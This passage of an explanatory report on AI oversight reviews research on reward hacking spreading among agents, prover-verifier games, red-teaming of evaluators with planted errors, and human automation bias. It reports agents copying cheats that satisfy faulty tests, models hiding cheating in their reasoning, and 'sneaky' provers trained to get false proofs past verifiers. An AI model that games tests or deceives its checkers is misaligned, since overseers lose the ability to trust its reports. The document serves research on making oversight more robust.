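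Penalising only outcomes is safer than penalising reasoning, but it can still give a model an incentive to hide its cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised only a model's final actions, and its reasoning still became less open about its cheating. The habit carried over to tasks the model had not trained on. Returning to an earlier version of the model removes the bad behaviour without training the model to escape detection.

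### When other AIs have already seen the error

Revising one AI's reward may not be enough if other AIs have learned from its answer. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a separate session in which a model worked on a task. The models received no training during the experiments, and the agents could influence one another only through what they read.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because the visible tests included the faulty one, agents could get a submission accepted by cheating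 but not by working honestly.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, but accepted cheats also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

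Vaid then showed some agents the accepted cheat followed by a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied the cheat after reading that it was against the rules. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who later saw the cheat (34%) also cheated.

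One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. They often mentioned it in their reasoning, and one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat on their own. But permission cannot explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats. The cheat also showed them a method that worked on a task where every honest program failed, and labelling the cheat as rejected does not hide that method. Failure put some pressure on the agents too. When six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

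The timing of warnings made a large difference. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. This is the same idea as withholding a reward until the outcome is clear, applied to what other agents read.

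Admitting the real problem also reduced copying more in some models than in others. When the record included a note that the test was wrong, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that copied the cheat dropped from 86% to 44%, but for gpt-5.6-luna it dropped only from 95% to 81%. All of these figures come from programming tasks with one impossible test, which creates an unusually strong temptation to cheat. Copying may be rarer where an honest solution can succeed.

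Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading. One result suggests that starting again without the old material might help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem that began with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

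## Searching for convincing errors and retraining the checker

Revising the reward changes the AI but not the evaluator, which will probably accept the next error of the same kind. To improve the evaluator, an overseer needs examples of wrong answers that it accepts. The overseer can wait for such errors to surface in ordinary use or search for them in red-team rounds. In each round, the overseer deliberately produces convincing errors, exposes them and retrains the evaluator on them.

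An overseer who waits for convincing errors to be discovered will see few of them. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 wrong answers a month and evaluators accept 2% of them, which makes 20 convincing errors. If 5% of these are discovered each month, the overseer will learn of one in the first month, perhaps after someone has relied on it. In a red-team round, the overseer trains a model to write wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, using questions whose answers are already known. If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, the overseer has 500 convincing errors and can identify them all immediately.

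The attacking model was searching for weak spots, so that 50% is closer to a warning of what could happen if training on the evaluator's verdicts pushed the AI towards the same weak spots. It is not an estimate of the false acceptance rate in ordinary use.

### Prover-verifier games

The theory behind many of these methods comes from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They adapted an idea from complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for being right. The prover sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whatever the truth. (In debate, a related method, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge.)

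Let y(x) be the correct answer to question x (1 for yes, 0 for no), π(x) the prover's message, and v(x, π(x)) the verifier's answer after reading it. A good verifier has two properties.

- **Completeness:** there is a prover π such that v(x, π(x)) = y(x) for every x. With the right help, the verifier always reaches the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π and every x, if v(x, π(x)) = 1, then y(x) = 1. No prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

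Soundness is a much stricter requirement than a low false acceptance rate. An evaluator that accepts 1% of the wrong answers it happens to receive may still have a weakness that an attacker can exploit every time.

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits to a way of checking before it sees the question, the prover does best by sending a real proof whenever one exists, and no message can convince the verifier of a false claim. Every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on, is then complete and sound, provided that a complete and sound way of checking exists. If the prover commits first, the verifier can use any information in its messages to spot false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, and the verifier has to guess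 from the base rate. If they commit at the same time, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores every message. This gives overseers a reason to decide what counts as an adequate proof before the AI starts writing one.

The experiments used very small neural networks. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a ten-by-ten image but could see only part of it, so the prover gave it a location to check. A verifier can do well in training by relying on an accidental quirk in the prover's messages, so Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept trying to fool it. Every claim it accepted from a prover with further training was true, as were 99% of those it accepted when the messages were optimised directly to fool it. When they attacked a verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover, none of the claims it accepted were true.

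### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, and grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. They trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

One prover model played two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. As the sneaky prover, it had to get the verifier to accept incorrect ones.

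1. The researchers collected solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, with the same comparison formula that developers use for reward models.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the prover against that verifier in both roles, and added its solutions to the next round's mixture.

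Only the mixture of solutions changed from one round to the next, so any improvement in the verifier came from better examples.

The prover's reward depended on how each solution scored compared with the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If d is the solution's score minus the average, the rewards were:

| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | +d | −d |
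| Incorrect, above-average score | −d | +d |
| Average score or below | −1 | −1 |

An unconvincing solution therefore received a reward of −1 whether or not it suited the prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding convincingness only when the solution was correct for the helpful prover or incorrect for the sneaky one, but this worked worse. The two provers seem to have developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without finding any errors, and even a very small classifier could do so throughout training. Any overseer who plants errors faces the same risk, because an evaluator that learns to recognize the style of the planted errors will appear to have learned to check.

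### What the rounds achieved

The sneaky prover's early solutions were often full of errors. One from the first round added 45 and 90 to get 110, then made several more mistakes. A solution from round 3 correctly found that two flatmates had 1,150 square feet to paint and that a gallon covered 400, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps followed correctly from that number, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75. Another round 3 solution made a less subtle error, giving November 11 days.

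To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them. In most of these tests, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the new prover's solutions were wrong and its solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Attacks generally needed more training steps against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had 1/100 of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against versions from after round 0, the first round. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until round 4. These results show that later verifiers were harder to fool, but not that they were sound, since a longer or different attack might have worked.

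When the verifier had only 1/10,000 of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

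They also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements, after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

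The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, where ten contractors worked under a one-minute limit and their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice would probably have raised their accuracy. If the finding is right, the same training that strengthens a verifier also produces a model that is better at fooling people. An overseer could use that model's solutions to train human evaluators, but should keep the model away from users.

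### The legibility tax

Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to reach correct answers, it got more problems right than the helpful prover did, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 80% for that prover and 60% for the helpful one.

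Some overseers should be willing to accept lower accuracy in exchange for legibility. Suppose an unintelligible AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a legible one answers 60. Evaluators accept 95% of right answers from both, but they accept 80% of the unintelligible AI's wrong answers and only 20% of the legible AI's. They would then accept 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones from the unintelligible AI, and 57 right answers and 8 wrong ones from the legible AI. An overseer who can easily ask someone else when an answer fails might prefer the legible AI, especially if a convincing error would do serious damage.

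Kirchner and colleagues suspected that much of the legibility tax came from using the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. They proposed having one model solve the problem and another turn the solution into something checkable. Kim and Lee built such a system, training the solver only for correctness. A translator then rewrites the solution for a small verifier without changing the final answer. A second, "sneaky" translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

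On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover-verifier game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Translation therefore avoids nearly all the loss of accuracy, although the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, since the ordinary game did far worse here than in Kirchner's experiment. Kim and Lee suggest this may be partly because their prover could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people, so it is unknown whether human evaluators would find them easier to judge.

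A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps its errors, and here the solver was wrong on 43% of problems. Kim and Lee's reward penalises a faithful translation of a wrong answer if the verifier finds it more convincing than average, so that the system doesn't learn to make wrong answers look good.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the meta-verifier

Checking a proof takes more than comparing a number with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a proof-writing model, released in November 2025, together with a verifier that needs no reference solution.

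They began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then give its own score, s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, it earned

1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 because of a made-up flaw gets the same reward as one that finds the real flaw. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws in a verifier's report exist and justify the score. They trained it on reports that mathematicians had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

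The average quality grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores remained just as accurate. But the quality grades came from the same meta-verifier that helped set the reward, so some of the improvement may only reflect what the meta-verifier tends to grade highly.

The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proofs. The proof's score counted for 76% of its reward, and an accurate, well-supported self-assessment counted for the other 24%. Suppose the model writes a flawed proof that the verifier will score as either 0 or 1. If the model claims the proof is correct, its reward is 1 when the verifier misses the flaw and 0 when the verifier finds it. If the model admits the flaw and gets full marks for its explanation, its reward is 0.76 when the verifier misses the flaw and 0.24 when the verifier finds it. Admitting the flaw therefore gives a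 higher average reward as long as the verifier finds more than half of such flaws.

As the proof-writing model improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. Asking mathematicians to label every new proof would have taken too long. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and a majority must confirm the flaw.
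3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, it gets a 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

A verifier's own repeated readings of a proof can be used to train it to find errors that it usually misses. If it has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in one reading, it has a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once in 64 independent readings. Training on the resulting label makes the verifier more likely to find such flaws the first time. But if every reading misses the flaw, the proof gets a score of 1, and training on that label teaches the verifier to accept the error.

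In the last two training iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this process could cost $3,000 per problem.

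### How later verifiers perform

DeepSeek's approach spread quickly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a much smaller model from NVIDIA used the same cycle of writing, checking and revising proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a larger NVIDIA system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. They largely kept DeepSeek's reward for proofs but dropped the part for self-assessment.

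Official graders gave the NVIDIA system full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own verifier and a separate jury of AI models that graded the proofs afterwards both estimated the total at about 32, with the excess entirely on Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a blind spot. A two-point gap is thin evidence, but it fits the correlated errors that Kohli found among AI judges.

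*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which models judged 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked each proof and located any errors. The test measured how often models gave the right verdict, and how often they rejected a flawed proof for a sound reason.

| Model | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected for a sound reason |
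|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the false acceptance rates would probably be lower on ordinary proofs. The last column still supports DeepSeek's reason for adding a meta-verifier. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections it did not adequately explain what was wrong. A proof-writing model that received such a report might try to fix a step that was already correct.

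Whether a meta-verifier helps in training is less certain. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, added one to the reward for a small verifier and saw little effect on how many problems a model solved with that verifier's feedback. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so this was not an exact replication.

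Overseers can also reduce false acceptances by changing how they combine verdicts. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw. At least one of eight independent checks will find it 57% of the time, but a majority will find it only about 0.04% of the time. In their experiments, majority voting made almost no difference.

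The best version of their method checks the whole proof first and then smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the false acceptance rate on olympiad proofs from about 32% to 16%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%. In the terms used earlier, a/f rose from about 2.8 to 5.4, so passing the check became stronger evidence that a proof was correct.

Retraining can make a checker too strict. Kong and colleagues' experts had concentrated on difficult proofs, most of which were wrong, and a verifier trained only on those might have learned to reject nearly everything. So the researchers had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs and added the repaired versions as examples of correct work. Red-team rounds also need correct answers, because otherwise an evaluator can catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

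### Where the correct labels come from

All of these methods need ground truth at some point. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, and DeepSeek's automatic labels were based on mathematicians' scores. Wu and Raghunathan use reference solutions, because a model that misses a flaw on its own can often find it by comparing the proof with a correct one. They train the verifier to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the reference. This roughly doubled a small model's success on hard mathematics problems, and the verifier didn't need the reference after training.

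In a few areas, developers can get labels without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to help train verifiers that read ordinary mathematical prose. *CoVerRL* (2026) uses no outside labels and treats the answer that a model gives most often as correct. More than 90% of the resulting rewards were accurate, but the rest are a problem for an overseer worried about convincing errors, because an error that most attempts share is treated as correct.

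In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), retraining a weak verifier on fresh ground truth made it harder to fool but did not make it accurate. An automated attack made small changes to programs and kept whichever version the verifier scored highest. When the verifier never changed, the attack needed no more than about 15 steps to find programs that the verifier overrated, and their true quality stayed at 0.178. When the researchers updated the verifier each round with the programs' true results, it came to underrate the kind of program the attack produced, and true quality reached 0.297. With a verifier that was always right, true quality reached 0.869.

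Ground truth can also be wrong, as it was for several TheoPhysEval problems. Huang and colleagues examined olympiad proofs that their method had rejected but human graders had marked as correct. In 8 of 10 cases with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and 9 of 20 with GPT-5, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B found one in only 1 of 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. Overseers should therefore send such disagreements to an expert before using them in training.

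### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

An evaluator can learn to find planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. They inserted errors into worked solutions, added an admission and the correct step after each one, and trained the models to produce both.

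The models learned to recognise planted errors but often missed natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, another recognised 83% and 20%. The planted multiplication errors were not obviously unrealistic, since 99% of a sample of natural errors for that model exactly matched one of 10,000 planted alternatives for the same step.

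Wu and colleagues think the difference lies in where errors occur. A model makes natural errors in situations that make the wrong step look right to it, whereas the researchers inserted theirs at random. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking work in progress, so a separate, larger verifier might do better. Although one of the three did much better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, covering every type of error was clearly not enough.

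Some natural errors contain no false step. *QED* (2026), a report on a system for writing proofs, describes models that changed a problem without saying so, by adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion or proving only a special case. The resulting proof can be correct throughout, so an evaluator trained only on proofs with a broken step might read every line carefully and still accept it.

Overseers can aim red-team rounds at an evaluator's known weaknesses. *SEVA* (2026) does this for a fact-checker by dividing errors into six categories and giving each category new test cases in proportion to the fact-checker's error rate on it. If the fact-checker is 90% accurate on four categories, 70% on the fifth and 50% on the sixth, then out of 120 test cases, the first four get 10 each, the fifth gets 30 and the sixth gets 50. After the first round, the researchers retrain the fact-checker on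 the new cases and older ones. But a kind of error missing from the list, such as a changed problem, gets no test cases, however often the fact-checker misses it.

A better source is the wrong answers that models produce while trying to be right. Dang and colleagues describe a "cognitive well", in which a model keeps revising a proof in response to a grader's objections until the grader accepts it, though it is still wrong. They cite an earlier system whose grader gave full marks five times in a row to a solution on 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, though most of those solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failures to a loophole in the grader's instructions.

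A system like this carries out the first part of a red-team round by accident, so the overseer only has to expose the errors and retrain the grader. To expose them, Dang and colleagues extract the claims that a proof depends on and give each one to fresh copies of the model that haven't seen the proof. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to disprove it. If a copy disproves it, the overseer has reason to doubt the original argument, however well it reads.

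An overseer can test whether retraining worked by setting aside some natural exposed errors and having both the old and new evaluators judge them. The old evaluator accepted all of these errors the first time, by definition, but it might reject some on a second reading just because its verdicts vary. If the old evaluator now accepts 70 out of 100 and the new one accepts 50, retraining has lowered the false acceptance rate on these errors by 20 percentage points, not 50.

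## Whether people get better at judging AI answers

A developer can retrain an automated checker on thousands of labelled errors and test it the same day. Human evaluators find out about far fewer errors, and it is harder to know what they learn from each one. They might get better at telling wrong answers from right ones, become more suspicious of every answer, or learn when an answer needs an independent check. Overseers can easily mistake suspicion for skill, because a suspicious evaluator also catches more errors.

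### Discrimination and suspicion

Signal detection theory, which researchers first used for problems such as reading radar screens, separates skill from suspicion. An evaluator scores a hit by rejecting a wrong answer and a false alarm by rejecting a right one. In the notation of earlier sections, the hit rate H is 1 − f and the false alarm rate FA is 1 − a. The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator some evidence that it is wrong, that wrong answers give more of it on average, and that the evaluator rejects an answer when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard measures:

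d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Discrimination, d′, measures how different right and wrong answers look to the evaluator. The position of the threshold, c, measures suspicion, and a lower c means the evaluator rejects answers more readily.

| Hypothetical evaluator | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ |
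|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| After becoming more suspicious | 80% | 33% | 1.28 |
| After becoming better at telling answers apart | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |

If an overseer planted 100 errors and counted how many each trained evaluator caught, both would get the same score. But if 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the suspicious evaluator catches 30 more errors than before training and rejects 207 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting an error is at least about seven times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

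More generally, the evaluator should reject an answer when the evidence is at least

p/(1 − p) × (cost of rejecting a right answer) / (cost of accepting a wrong one)

times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. If 90% of answers are right and an accepted error is nine times as costly as a false alarm, this number is 1 and the best c is 0. An evaluator with a d′ of 1.28 would then catch 74% of wrong answers and reject 26% of right ones. In these terms, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside planted errors, so that suspicion alone does not earn a good score.

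A persuasive presentation could affect either measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI models that oversee other AI systems, describes two ways a long record of careful-looking steps could affect the overseer. It could make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′, or it could give the overseer more to doubt and lead it to reject more right answers, which would lower c. On a test with only wrong answers, the second effect would look like an improvement.

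Evaluators who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that it is worth checking, which is a separate skill. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an accepted error wastes five hours. Checking then saves time on average if the answer has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. Evaluators who are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones can therefore still do well if they have good checks and use them.

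### Exposure to planted failures

Psychologists studied this kind of checking long before language models. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one from the analysis. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check all of this by clicking to reveal instrument readings. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail. For half of the participants it did fail in training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenters gave feedback after each 20-minute unit.

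In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid first missed a fault after nine correct alarms. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The experienced group had also been looking at more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14. At the second missed fault, the warned group's failure rate was 22% and the experienced group's was 18%, so the warned group seems to have learned from one failure during the test much of what the others had learned in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference at the first miss was statistically significant.

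The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm correctly but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it, with nearly equal proportions in each group. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse: trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at more readings when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn that a particular function is unreliable, which is reasonable if the rest of the system works well. But this means that training overseers on false citations may do little to help them catch errors in arithmetic.

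Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. Half saw the aid give a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. When the aid gave five correct diagnoses before the final failure, none of the 22 participants who had seen an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who had not. After 20 correct diagnoses, over about two hours, the numbers were two and three. These groups are too small to establish that the benefit fades, and participants who had seen an early failure still checked slightly more of the relevant readings throughout, 97% compared with 92%. But the result gives little reason to expect the benefit of one training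 session to last for months.

People who opened more readings did not always notice more. Of the 11 people who followed the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. Bahner and colleagues had found the same problem in about a fifth of their participants who followed false advice. An overseer who only records whether evaluators opened a source will therefore overestimate how much they checked.

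Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that it affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The two experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because planted failures reduced the errors they resembled, at least for a short time.

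### What feedback teaches

Instrument readings show whether a diagnosis is right, but people evaluating AI answers often have no equivalent check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn about a language model when they are told the truth afterwards and when they aren't.

Jones and colleagues had psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rate their confidence. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The students were told only that they would talk to "an advisor" that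 might not always be correct.

In the first experiment, 123 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95% of participants if its first four answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right, and 61% if all had been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 participants got no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference.

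Feedback made participants trust an unreliable adviser less, but it did not help them recognise false answers. On the fifth question of the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 82% of participants when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that was not statistically significant. In signal detection terms, participants had adjusted their threshold for accepting an answer based on the adviser's record, but their ability to tell true answers from false ones (d′) was close to zero.

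The third experiment shows how this can go wrong. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 participants to different combinations of adviser and feedback. This time, the last question was one the participant had answered correctly with high confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

| Adviser's earlier record | Persuaded of a false answer, without feedback | Persuaded of a false answer, with feedback |
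|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

These figures are for participants who had a conversation with the adviser. Feedback protected people from the adviser that had always been wrong, but apparently made them more vulnerable to the one that had always been right. Both reactions are reasonable, since an adviser with four correct answers deserves more trust than one with none. But an evaluator has to catch the occasional error from a usually reliable AI, and learning that the AI is usually right does not help with that.

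Participants could, to some extent, tell right answers from wrong ones where they knew more. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question participants had answered with high confidence. Pooling both experiments, the adviser persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.8. In the second experiment, this gap did not grow over the next few conversations, which suggests that it came from what participants already knew about the subject.

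Participants were also poor at working out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated the true explanation, that it "was instructed to argue for an incorrect answer", about as likely as "made errors" (5.9 and 5.7 out of 7). Telling overseers only that an answer was wrong therefore doesn't give them all the information they need to predict the next error.

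### Learning the signs of false or machine-written text

Another approach is to teach evaluators what to look for. Clark, August and colleagues tried this in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), where evaluators had to tell GPT-3's writing from people's. Untrained evaluators did no better than guessing. After short training with instructions or examples, the best group reached 55% accuracy, but the gains were not statistically significant across stories, news articles and recipes. Longer practice may help more. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues studied a game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to find where a machine had taken over from a human writer. Players varied widely in skill, and with suitable incentives they improved over time.

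Detecting machine-written text is only loosely related to judging AI answers, though. When every answer comes from an AI, knowing this does not help an evaluator find the false ones. The phrases that give away one model's text may also disappear with the next model, so practice at spotting them can become outdated.

Training people to recognise manipulation is closer to the problem of judging AI answers, but researchers have disagreed about whether it makes people more discerning or more cynical. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) reviews games that expose players to common tricks of misinformation. Some researchers found that the games mainly made players more sceptical, including of true content. But a field study on YouTube with 22,632 people found that a short animation about manipulation made people better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content.

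Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people the signs of misinformation without making them generally suspicious. They identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They then randomly assigned 749 US adults to one of five conditions. In the main condition, participants read about the strategies, practised on three claims with feedback, and were reminded that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. Participants in all conditions rated how believable they found 20 claims, of which 7 were true and 13 were written by an AI to be false.

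The gap between participants' ratings of true and false claims on a seven-point scale was 0.23 points wider with the full training than with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%. The training helped more on unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, than on familiar ones, where it barely changed. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so any improvement did not come from participants becoming more suspicious of all claims.

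The reminder mattered for one of the AI evaluators that Guo and colleagues tested. When they taught Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies alone, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. Adding the reminder raised its ratings of true claims and lowered its ratings of false ones. An equivalent reminder for evaluators of AI answers might be that a confident sentence in place of a proof step is a reason to check the step, not to reject the proof.

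Suspicion and skill can also last for different lengths of time. In a pilot of *ShieldUp!* (2025), a mobile game about online scams for people in India, players became better at identifying scams and more sceptical of genuine offers, but the added scepticism faded. An overseer who tests evaluators only on the day of training could therefore overestimate how many false alarms they will raise later.

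### Doctors who received wrong advice

Some of the most direct evidence on how trained professionals respond to false AI advice comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

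| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
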